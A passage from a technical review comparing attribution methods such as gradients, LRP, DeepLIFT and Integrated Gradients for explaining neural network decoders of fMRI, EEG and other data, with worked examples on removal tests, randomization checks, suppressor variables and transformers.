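The most faithful methods agreed least with other evidence. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring voxels carrying redundant information, since a faithful map leaves out the voxels that the network did not need.

They recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for researchers who want to understand the network's decisions. If computing time is limited, these researchers can use DeepLIFT instead, or Integrated Gradients if DeepLIFT does not support their network. For researchers who want to learn how mental states relate to brain activity, they recommend sensitivity analysis, preferably Guided Backpropagation for convolutional networks with ReLUs and Gradient Analysis for other networks.

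The advice had changed over two years. In 2021, Thomas and colleagues recommended backward decomposition, which they then took to include DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, based on tests with photographs and text. The preprint of the benchmark, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, still recommended LRP alongside the reference-based methods and SmoothGrad alongside the other sensitivity methods. The final article added the randomization checks and dropped LRP and SmoothGrad from its recommendations. But DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did no better than LRP in any column of the table, so the results do not explain why the article kept them and dropped LRP.

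Redundancy also can't explain why gradient maps are larger than contribution maps, although it can explain why a faithful map is smaller than the map from a linear analysis. Suppose three voxels carry the same signal and the network computes its logit as 2x₁. The derivatives are 2, 0 and 0, so a gradient map leaves out the two unused voxels, just as a contribution map does. So if the sensitivity methods highlight the superior temporal gyrus, the networks must respond to activity there.

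A voxel can have a large derivative and a small contribution if its value is close to the reference. Averaging across scans may add to the difference, because a voxel that contributes 3 in one scan and −3 in another has an average contribution of zero, while its absolute derivative could be the same in both. Separating these explanations would require signed Gradient Analysis maps and unsigned gradient × input maps, and the benchmark includes neither.

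### What setting voxels to zero rewards

In a linear model, setting a voxel to zero lowers the output by the voxel's weight times its value, which is its gradient × input score. The removal test then measures the same quantity as the method it is supposed to judge. Suppose that a network decides between faces and places by the difference between their logits,

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

and that a scan has the values (0.2, 1.5, 4). The difference is 1.6, so the network chooses faces. The first voxel has the largest derivative and the third has the largest gradient × input score. If the average scan is (−1.8, 1.5, 3.5), removing either voxel changes s as follows:

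| Voxel removed | s with zero as replacement | s with the average as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, ranked first by the gradient | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| x₃, ranked first by gradient × input | −2.4 | 1.1 |

Replacing gradient × input's choice with zeros reverses the decision, but replacing the gradient's choice with zeros does not. Using averages instead gives the opposite result. The network and the two rankings are the same in both columns, so which method looks more faithful depends on the replacement value.

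Gradient × input and LRP-0 implicitly use zero as their reference, and Integrated Gradients used it as one of its two references. This gave them an advantage, but it cannot fully explain why they did well, because DeepLIFT SHAP took its references from the data and also did well.

The sign of the scores also matters. Gradient Analysis would remove x₂ second, because its derivative has an absolute value of 2. But x₂ counted against faces, so removing it after x₁ raises s from 1 to 4 and increases the network's confidence in the right answer. Methods that keep the sign of a contribution remove such voxels last. Keeping the sign of the derivative is not enough, since a negative derivative multiplied by negative activity is a positive contribution. Guided Backpropagation did poorly even though it can produce negative scores.

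Thomas and colleagues take a fall to chance as a sign that the removal has destroyed all the information the network used, but in their own results accuracy sometimes fell below chance. They suggest this happened because the altered maps consistently resembled another mental state. With two states, a network that is right 40 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 60 per cent of the time, since one could reverse its answers. Accuracy is likely to fall below chance when a signed map for the correct state sets the order of removal, because the evidence for that state is removed first and the evidence against it remains. In the example, the network switches its answer to places once x₃ is removed, although x₁ still counts in favour of faces.

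Setting inputs to zero can itself lower a model's accuracy. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested foundation models for EEG, which are networks trained on large collections of recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. They disabled each electrode with a probability of one half, either by setting its signal to zero or by leaving it out of the input. For a model called BrainOmni, zeros lowered accuracy by 12.8 percentage points and leaving the electrodes out lowered it by 2.4. For NeuroRVQ, the losses were 11.9 and 4.8 points. Most of the loss with zeros therefore came from the way the models handled them and not from missing information. These models accept a variable number of electrodes, but a convolutional network for brain volumes needs a value for every voxel, so it can't be tested the same way. The result is still a reason to distrust a test that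 uses only one replacement.

The methods ranked differently in a test on photographs that used a different replacement. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did considerably better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In the brain benchmark, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were among the better methods, while Guided Backpropagation was among the worse ones. The studies also differ in their networks, their data and the size of the removed regions, so the replacement may not be the only cause. Binder and colleagues call removal tests imperfect, partly because other alterations would give other results.

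### The linear analysis as a yardstick

The advice to use sensitivity analysis for learning about the brain depends on treating the linear analysis and the literature as standards, but neither reliably shows which voxels carry information. The linear analysis tests one voxel at a time, so it cannot find a pattern that exists only across several. A map that correctly marks a suppressor variable, a voxel that helps the network only by cancelling noise in another, would also agree less with the linear analysis. NeuroQuery could not distinguish left-hand from right-hand movements, so Thomas and colleagues had to compare both with a single map for "hand".

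Earlier in the same line of research, Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues (2018) decoded the same four kinds of picture in 100 people and explained the decisions with LRP. Their paper, *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*, reported that this approach identified the appropriate brain regions better than three conventional analyses, including the general linear model. If that is right, some of the disagreement with the linear model that the benchmark counts as a weakness of LRP could be a merit.

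Choosing an explanation method because it reproduces a standard analysis is also circular. A researcher who trusts the standard analysis can run it without training a network. The network is useful where it finds something the standard analysis misses, and there the method's past agreement with that analysis is weak support for its explanation. Thomas and colleagues are more cautious on this point than their recommendation suggests. They replaced the preprint's term "biological plausibility" with "alignment with other empirical evidence", and they advise researchers to compare every explanation with standard analyses. They also think simpler models would be enough for many studies with few mental states and at most about a hundred people.

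### What a randomization check rewards

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced both randomization checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They noticed that some heatmaps of photographs look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using the network. They tested whether heatmaps depend on the network at all by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and separately by training networks on shuffled labels.

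The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. However, both passed in the brain benchmark.

Brain maps lack the sharp outlines of photographs, which may make it harder for Guided Backpropagation to reproduce the input. The networks in the benchmark are also shallow, although Adebayo and colleagues saw the failure in small networks too. A method could also pass the benchmark's checks by changing more than DeepLIFT did, even if it did not change completely. The published results do not show which of these differences mattered.

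For the contribution methods, how much the maps appear to change when a network's layers are randomised depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from gradient × input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of layers. The old and new maps stayed similar when they compared absolute scores, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

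Gradient × input shows why this happens. Take four voxels with the values (5, 5, 0.1, 0.1), and suppose that randomising the weights changes the slopes completely:

| | Slopes | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 5, −5, 0.1, −0.1 |
| Random network | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 5, 5, −0.1, −0.1 |

The two lists of slopes are unrelated. The two lists of scores also have zero correlation, but their absolute values are identical because both contain the same scan. Mutual information detects this shared pattern, so we would expect contribution methods to score badly in the benchmark even if they responded fully to the change in the network. This argument does not explain why DeepLIFT SHAP, which also multiplies by differences between inputs, is an exception.

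Binder and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that a useless map can score very well. The similarity measure in many such checks, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A method that produced fresh random noise each time would have a covariance near zero and so a nearly perfect result. Mutual information has the same property, because independent noise carries no information about other noise. The gradients of deep networks can resemble noise, so part of their success in these checks may reflect noise in the maps and not dependence on the network.

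Besides the preserved scale of the activations, the same paper gives two reasons why even a perfect explanation should change only partly when randomisation leaves the lower layers intact. If a pixel has no effect on those layers' output, no layer above them can use it, and its relevance should stay at zero. In networks with connections that skip layers, the output may also barely change. After the researchers randomised one layer of the image network ResNet-34, its logits still correlated with the original ones. These two arguments apply less to the brain benchmark, which randomised all the weights, but the argument about noise applies in full. Binder and colleagues conclude that the checks can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. On this view, DeepLIFT SHAP's good result removes one objection to the method but doesn't show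 that it explains the network better than LRP.

### Comparisons on EEG

Simulated EEG recordings allow a test that real recordings don't, because researchers know where they put the signal. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes and hid a brief signal in realistic noise. Depending on the task, their networks had to identify when the signal occurred, its frequency or which half of the brain it came from. As the noise increased, accuracy on the timing task fell from 99.5 to 73.7 per cent.

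Of the twelve methods they compared, DeepLIFT placed the largest share of its relevance on the true signal for timing and frequency, closely followed by LRP and gradient × input. Grad-CAM was best at locating the signal on the scalp, but its coarse resolution made it one of the worst at timing. The true signal is a known property of the data, but a network might use only part of it. A map that covers only that part can still score well on timing and frequency, because the score is the share of relevance that falls on the signal.

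The randomization results were the reverse of those for fMRI. Maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation stayed similar after the researchers randomized the weights or labels, while those from DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input changed. The similarity measures may partly explain this. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used a linear correlation and SSIM, which miss the shared pattern of absolute values that mutual information detects. This could explain why the contribution methods passed the test, but not why the gradient failed it.

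*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* used real EEG from experiments on imagined movement, reactions to errors and drowsiness at the wheel. It compared seven methods with random maps on two networks and 3,000 samples. Setting short stretches of the signal to zero changed the output by amounts that correlated well with the scores of gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with median correlations between 0.4 and 1. For the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution, an earlier relative of Guided Backpropagation, the medians were mostly around 0, no better than for random maps. Removing less than a tenth of the data in the order given by the four better methods reduced the probability of the predicted class to below 0.2.

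This agrees with the removal test on fMRI, but the two results are not independent evidence about faithfulness. Both studies replaced values with zeros. The EEG study also used zeros as the reference for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and explains its result with a linear model in which the output changes by the weight times the input. For the five methods that all three studies tested, the results are:

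| Method | Removal, fMRI | Removal, real EEG | Randomization, fMRI | Randomization, simulated EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | worse | worse | better | worse |
| Guided Backpropagation | worse | worse | better | worse |
| Gradient × input | better | better | worse | better |
| LRP | better | better | worse | better |
| DeepLIFT | better | better | worse | better |

A newer comparison found that the same attribution method can perform very differently on different networks. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied six methods to five EEG foundation models. They masked one electrode at a time and correlated the fall in the model's output with the relevance the method assigned to each electrode. On recordings from a hospital collection, occlusion reached a correlation of 0.991 for normal EEG with EEGMamba but −0.412 with BIOT. Integrated Gradients reached 0.979 for abnormal EEG with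 CBraMod and 0.094 with BIOT. No method was best for every model and task.

The low figure for occlusion is odd because occlusion, like the test, masks parts of the input and measures the fall in the output, so it should nearly reproduce the test. The negative correlation suggests that details such as the replacement value or the way of averaging can determine the result. Ma and Wang suspect that the models with low scores had not learned the task well. Their hospital figures come from one normal and one abnormal subject, so the exact values may not generalise.

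The results for timing are weaker still. For EEGMamba, SHAP ranked the time segments exactly as the test did (a correlation of 1), while occlusion had a correlation of −0.4. But there were only five segments, so a random ranking would match the test perfectly about once in 120 attempts. The comparison also leaves out LRP, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient, so it provides little evidence about which family is best. It does suggest that a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another.

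Researchers use rankings of attribution methods from earlier studies to choose methods for their own. *Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* uses DeepLIFT and a version of LRP because earlier work found them the best methods for EEG. Širca and colleagues cite the simulation study when they choose LRP and gradient × input, but they use the maps only to check whether the relevance falls on plausible parts of the scalp. They call a plausible map necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can be trusted.

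Even with one network and one good method, explanations can vary in quality from sample to sample. In the study of real EEG, one network's correlations for imagined movement ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, even for the largest stretches of removed signal. In one error, the heatmap gave the most relevance to electrode CP3. When the researchers set that electrode to zero, the probability of the predicted class rose from 0.6 to 0.98, so they rejected the map. They recommend running such a test on every heatmap and printing the result beneath it.

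## Whether a relevant feature carries information

A heatmap can pass a removal test and still give high relevance to a voxel that carries no information about the mental state. This happens with suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling noise in other features. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Age then receives a high score, although age alone would not help a doctor predict the disease.

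### A feature that only cancels noise

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reduce the problem to two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Let s be 1 when a person looks at faces and −1 when they look at places. The disturbance d, perhaps an effect of the heartbeat, is independent of s and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of x₁ identifies the picture correctly 69 per cent of the time, and x₂ alone does no better than guessing. But the model x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it is always right.

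The table shows the scores for two scans of faces. Both have an output of 1 and differ only in the disturbance.

| Method | d = 3, input (4, 3) | d = −3, input (−2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, zero reference | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference with s = −1 and the same d | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

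All three families generally credit x₂. In the second scan, the contribution methods count x₁ against faces and x₂ in favour, although only x₁ contains the signal. The LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions gives x₂ no credit in the first scan and all the credit in the second.

The last row is an exception. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) states that Integrated Gradients assigns importance to a suppressor whatever the reference, but the paper's formula does not follow from the method's definition. By that definition, x₂ scores zero if it equals its reference value. Choosing such a reference deliberately requires knowing that x₂ is only noise. Averaging over references from the data doesn't help here, because both features average zero, so the scores are again 4 and −3.

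Looking only at the highest scores does not solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues analyse two channels whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, where only the first channel contains the signal. The best linear model has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 3.2 times as large as the informative channel's.

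Removal tests give higher scores to attribution methods that credit suppressors. In the first example, setting x₂ to zero leaves x₁ as the output and lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent. Wilming and colleagues prove that two common tests, one that removes a feature and one that shuffles its values, assign importance to a suppressor whenever the noise in the two channels is correlated.

### From weights to activation patterns

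In 2014, Stefan Haufe and other researchers proposed a remedy for linear models, which Gjølbye and colleagues extend to nonlinear ones. A linear model's weights describe how to extract the signal from the channels. An activation pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a model with output ŝ and weights w, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σw / Var(ŝ)

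where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The output has a variance of 1, so

a₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The suppressor x₂ gets zero because the output no longer contains the disturbance. If training had left its weight at −0.5, the output would be s + 0.5d and the pattern would be (1.5, 1). The pattern would correctly show that x₂ is related to the output, but x₂ would still carry no information about s.

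An activation pattern describes the whole data set, so it is the same for every scan. It can also assign nonzero values to features that the model ignores. If three voxels carry the same signal and the model uses only the first, all three get the same value. The pattern is therefore more useful for scientific inference than for auditing a model.

Gjølbye and colleagues' method for nonlinear models, PatternLocal, explains one input at a time. It approximates the network near the input with a linear model, using the gradient or a method such as LIME. It then computes an activation pattern from training samples, giving more weight to those close to the input. The pattern uses the linear model's output instead of the true labels, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the task. The method works with groups of features, such as image patches, to limit the number of samples needed.

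In their example, the label is the sign of s₁·s₂, and a model sees three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁·s₂. At s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ scores as high as x₁. The linear approximation at this point is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant, which reduces to s₁ + 2s₂ plus a constant because d cancels. If s₁ and s₂ have equal variances, the activation pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0), which gives x₃ a score of zero.

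This derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method gives nearby samples more weight. Inside a small neighbourhood, the samples vary about equally in every direction, so the correlation that identifies a suppressor weakens. In the two-feature example with a normally distributed s, a Gaussian weighting with a width of 1 gives a pattern of about (0.56, −0.44) instead of (1, 0). As the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the ordinary weights. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to reveal correlations but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold. After an extensive search for good settings, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on images with known answers.

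### A false positive or a fact about the model?

Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score for a feature implies that the feature is associated with the target. The gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual versions of SHAP lack this property. In their view, the common uses of explanations depend on it. Without it, a doctor might reject a sound model because its heatmap highlights healthy tissue, or a scientist might pursue a gene that has nothing to do with a disease. In hiring, a high score for an applicant's sex could mean that the model discriminates or that it is removing the effect of sex from another feature.

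They even question whether the model x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂, since its output is statistically independent of x₂. The answer depends on whether x₂ changes alone or together with x₁. A stronger disturbance raises both features by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged, while raising only x₂ lowers it. Attribution methods measure the effect of changing x₂ alone.

The reply is that the score is true of the model, because the model's formula contains x₂ and its accuracy depends on it. *WOMBAT* judges explanations of molecular networks by this standard. Discarding x₂ as irrelevant would lower the model's accuracy by 31 percentage points. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, in order to remove the others. The score for x₂ is correct as a claim about the network, though it is a false positive as a claim about the brain.

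The statistical association property is too strict for some problems. In the example with three features, the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so neither x₁ nor x₂ by itself is associated with the label. The property would therefore rule out credit for all three features. Requiring only an association in combination with other features would be too lenient, because a suppressor also meets that condition. Telling a relevant feature from a suppressor requires knowing how the data arose, in this case that x₁ contains part of the signal and x₃ contains only the disturbance.

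This difficulty supports Haufe and colleagues' main demand, which is that researchers start with the question a user needs answered, formally define a correct answer, and only then design and test a method. They argue that, at present, the algorithm often defines the importance it is supposed to measure.

### Images with known answers

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images so that they knew which pixels were informative. Each 64 × 64 image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. In another, both shapes appear, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness. In a third, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

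Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape then shares noise with the pixels inside it. Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to three kinds of model, each trained to at least 80 per cent accuracy. One of their measures is the share of total relevance that falls on informative pixels. It does not penalise a map for leaving out those that the model didn't need.

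Most methods scored worse with smoothed noise. On the tasks with moving shapes and matching shapes, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model then beat nearly all of them, probably because the shapes have sharper edges than a smooth background. So a high score doesn't prove that a map explains the model. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may use the pixels around a shape to cancel noise, and the test counts relevance there as an error. Two methods that extend activation patterns to deep networks did best on the matching task, where the shapes are fixed, but less well when the shape moved.

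In 2019, researchers used LRP to discover that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. *Feature salience* (2026), by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, examines this famous success and tests whether such a heatmap is good evidence. The team trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of dogs from 4,800 of cats. In one version of the data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The table shows the percentage of random dog-cat pairs that a network ranked in the right order.

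| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the networks in the first row learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and their performance dropped when it stopped being one. Yet the heatmaps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The watermark's area received about twice the image's average relevance when the test image had a watermark, and about the average when it did not. Across the five methods, which included Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure. Whether the training watermarks had been mostly on dogs or on half of each class explained only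 2 to 3 per cent.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives the scores more than anything the network has learned. To support this, they reverse the colour encoding so that dark pixels have high values. The pictures and the networks' performance stay practically the same, but for several methods the watermark now lowers the relevance assigned to the area it covers.

The reference input explains part of this reversal. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and adds half its brightness to the output. Gradient × input gives it a score of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With the encoding reversed, the pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −0.5, so its score is −0.05. The network makes the same decision, but zero now means white instead of black. For methods with a zero reference, a pixel's salience depends partly on its distance from zero. But the reference cannot explain every result,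 because deconvolution and one version of LRP still highlighted the watermark with the encoding reversed.

The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence for the salience hypothesis than they seem. They did worse when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the watermarks affected their outputs, and assigning them some relevance may have been correct. The comparison between the other two kinds of network is stronger evidence, because only one of them treated the watermark as evidence for a dog. But Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, and the sign of the scores might have distinguished these two kinds. The study also covers only one network design, with default settings for the attribution methods.

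A watermark highlighted in a single heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the watermark to tell the classes apart. The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 per cent is much better evidence, and measuring it doesn't require a heatmap.

### Networks and equations with known answers

In the tests with images, the researchers know the answer for the data but not exactly how the network uses the data. *WOMBAT* avoids this problem by using 14 networks whose weights its researchers set by hand. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule, and none made a mistake on millions of test molecules. If an explanation highlights the wrong atoms, the error comes from the attribution method.

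The results depended strongly on how the network combined information in its last step. With one design, the gradient and gradient × input did fairly well but credited only one copy of a pattern that occurred several times. With another, the output was saturated and both methods failed. Integrated Gradients did best with the second design and ranked the atoms perfectly for most of the patterns, but for one pattern it failed on about 15 per cent of the molecules.

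In one molecule, it gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more relevance than some of the atoms inside, although the carbon had no effect on the final prediction. The researchers traced the error to the line between the reference and the molecule, where all the atoms are only partly present. A small network shows how this can happen:

f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2)

If each feature is either 0 or 1, the output always equals x₁, so x₂ makes no difference. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises only in the middle third, where x₂ does affect it. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. For a network that simply returns x₁, it gives 1 and 0, even though the two networks differ only on inputs that never occur.

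*WOMBAT* used the same weakness to build a network that predicted correctly while Integrated Gradients spread its relevance over irrelevant atoms. The paper cautions that hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in trained ones. Its test also treats the network's rule as the right answer, so it does not measure whether a method credits suppressors.

When the equations governing a system are known, researchers can compare an explanation with the system itself as well as with the network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system a short time ahead. From the equations, the researchers calculated how the true future state responds to small changes in the present one. They put these true derivatives into the formulas of three groups of methods: the gradient; gradient × input and LRP; and the methods with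 an explicit reference.

The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical version of the same formula, except for the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. Correlations with a version from another group were only 0.19 to 0.33. This supports the view that the groups measure different things, but it does not show which formula is best, because each method was compared with the physical version of its own formula.

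Good forecasts did not guarantee realistic explanations. In the stable parts of the system, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. In the unstable region between the stable parts, the forecasts were worse but the explanations generally agreed better with the physics. Similarly, an accurate brain decoder could have learned a relationship that doesn't resemble the one in the brain.

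### LRP on EEG foundation models

Nobody has such equations for real brain recordings, but some tasks have an expected answer. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used one of these tasks in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* to check LRP on LaBraM, an EEG foundation model with 5.8 million parameters. LaBraM is a transformer, a network that combines information from different parts of its input through an operation called attention, so they used a version of LRP with special rules for attention.

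For the check, they trained the model to detect heartbeats, whose electrical field also reaches the scalp. The model achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart, low on the back of the head. Judging by the watermark study, Iz could also have scored highest simply because the heart signal is strong there. But when the model had to predict how emotionally aroused a person felt, with the same electrode layout, the relevance was concentrated elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the maps reflect the task.

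Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues then trained the model to tell whether people were moving, or imagining moving, their left or right fist. Of the five training runs that adapted the whole pretrained model, two reached more than 70 per cent accuracy on new people, and the other three did little better than chance. In the unsuccessful models, electrodes near the eyes had high relevance. In the successful ones, relevance was concentrated in electrodes at the sides of the head, closer to brain areas linked to eye movement than to those for the hands. A target on the left or right of the screen had shown people which fist to use, so the models may have detected where people were looking. The researchers call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

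The explanation is plausible for the successful models. It does not easily account for the others, because a strategy based on gaze should also work on new people who saw targets on the same sides. Those models may instead have memorised accidental features of the training recordings. An electrode near the eyes can also be a suppressor if the model uses it to subtract eye movements from the other channels.

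The heatmap alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Clark and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can often tell informative features from suppressors by combining a model of all the features with tests of each feature alone. Here, researchers could test whether the eye electrodes alone predict which fist a person used. If they do, the model could use them as a shortcut, but if they don't, their high relevance may only mean that the model is using them to cancel noise.

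In Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues' study, the map for arousal repeatedly highlighted central electrodes over areas involved in movement. These electrodes did not stand out when the model predicted how pleasant people felt, although participants reported arousal and pleasantness with the same thumb movements. This led the researchers to a new hypothesis, that arousal may involve a special readiness to move. However, the model's accuracy was only about 55 per cent, and the map's sign sometimes reversed between training runs. The map is enough to justify an experiment, but not to conclude that these areas carry information about arousal.

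### Why correlated features have no stable ranking

Features that do carry information cause a different problem if they are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring voxels with almost the same signal. Two training runs might produce these models:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

If the voxels differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by only 0.08, so both models can be equally accurate. But the first relies mainly on x₁ and the second mainly on x₂.

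Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it ranks one feature above another whenever the first has a higher importance in the model.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it ranks one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of scores that add up to the output.)

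A complete ranking must put either x₁ or x₂ first. If it puts x₁ first and is stable, it does so for g too. But x₂ is more important in g, so the ranking is not faithful to g. Likewise, a stable ranking that puts x₂ first is not faithful to f.

Importance here means a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value across many inputs. The theorem therefore does not limit how well a heatmap can explain one decision of one network. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, concerns a model's behaviour near a single input.

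The proof assumes that training can produce two models that rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, though other researchers use the term for the existence of many different models with similar accuracy. The proof depends almost entirely on this assumption, so the important question is when it holds.

The theorem follows from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and random training favors neither, then each is equally likely to rank above the other. This argument doesn't need the features to be correlated, since two independent but equally useful features could also swap ranks. Correlation makes the problem worse by allowing large differences in importance, as in f and g, with almost no loss of accuracy. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, and if one is clearly better, the ranking may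 be stable. The theorem also doesn't apply to a training procedure that always returns the same model.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of them. In models built from decision trees, the order of two interchangeable features can reverse between two training runs half the time. They propose averaging the importance scores of many separately trained models and reporting a tie when two features are indistinguishable. They recommend at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1 per cent. The average describes what training tends to produce and may not match any single network.

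Averaging importance scores over retrained models does not remove suppressors. In the example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, every linear model that recovers s exactly must subtract x₂ from x₁, so x₂ would get the same importance each time. A stable score is therefore not evidence that a feature carries information about the target.

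## Language models: explaining the choice of the next token

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and pass the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens. It scores pairs of tokens by comparing one token's "query" with the other's "key", turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' "values". A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the lists, which researchers call the residual stream, and a normalization step before each block rescales the block's input to a standard size. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a logit for every token in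 its vocabulary.

All three families of methods can be applied to language models. The features are the entries of the token embeddings, often thousands per token, and a token's relevance is the sum of its entries' scores.

### One logit or the difference between two

A language model should continue the text "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". A researcher can explain either the logit of "Anna" or the difference when the logit of "Tom" is subtracted from it. If one attention head (a unit of the attention block with its own queries, keys and values) lowers the logit of "Tom" by 2 and leaves that of "Anna" unchanged, it scores 0 for the logit of "Anna" and 2 for the difference.

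Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, explain the logit of a single token. They avoid the probability because its gradient vanishes when the model is confident, and because any error at the final softmax would spread through the whole network. They concede that their method therefore misses components that help a token by suppressing its rivals. Explaining the difference between the token's logit and a rival's captures these components, but the researcher has to choose the rival.

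### Why the methods separate in a transformer

Gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions in a ReLU network without biases because halving the input halves every value in the network. Transformers lack this property even without explicit biases. Halving both an attention weight and the value it multiplies reduces their product to a quarter. Softmax gives equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias. Many feed-forward blocks also use gated units, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. DeepLIFT already gave wrong totals for such products in LSTMs.

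Normalization causes the most extreme failure, because halving its input changes nothing. Take a list with two entries, (3, 4), and divide each by the root of their mean square, 3.54. The first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Raising the first entry raises this output, but raising the second entry lowers it by increasing the divisor. Gradient × input gives

first entry: 0.54

second entry: −0.54

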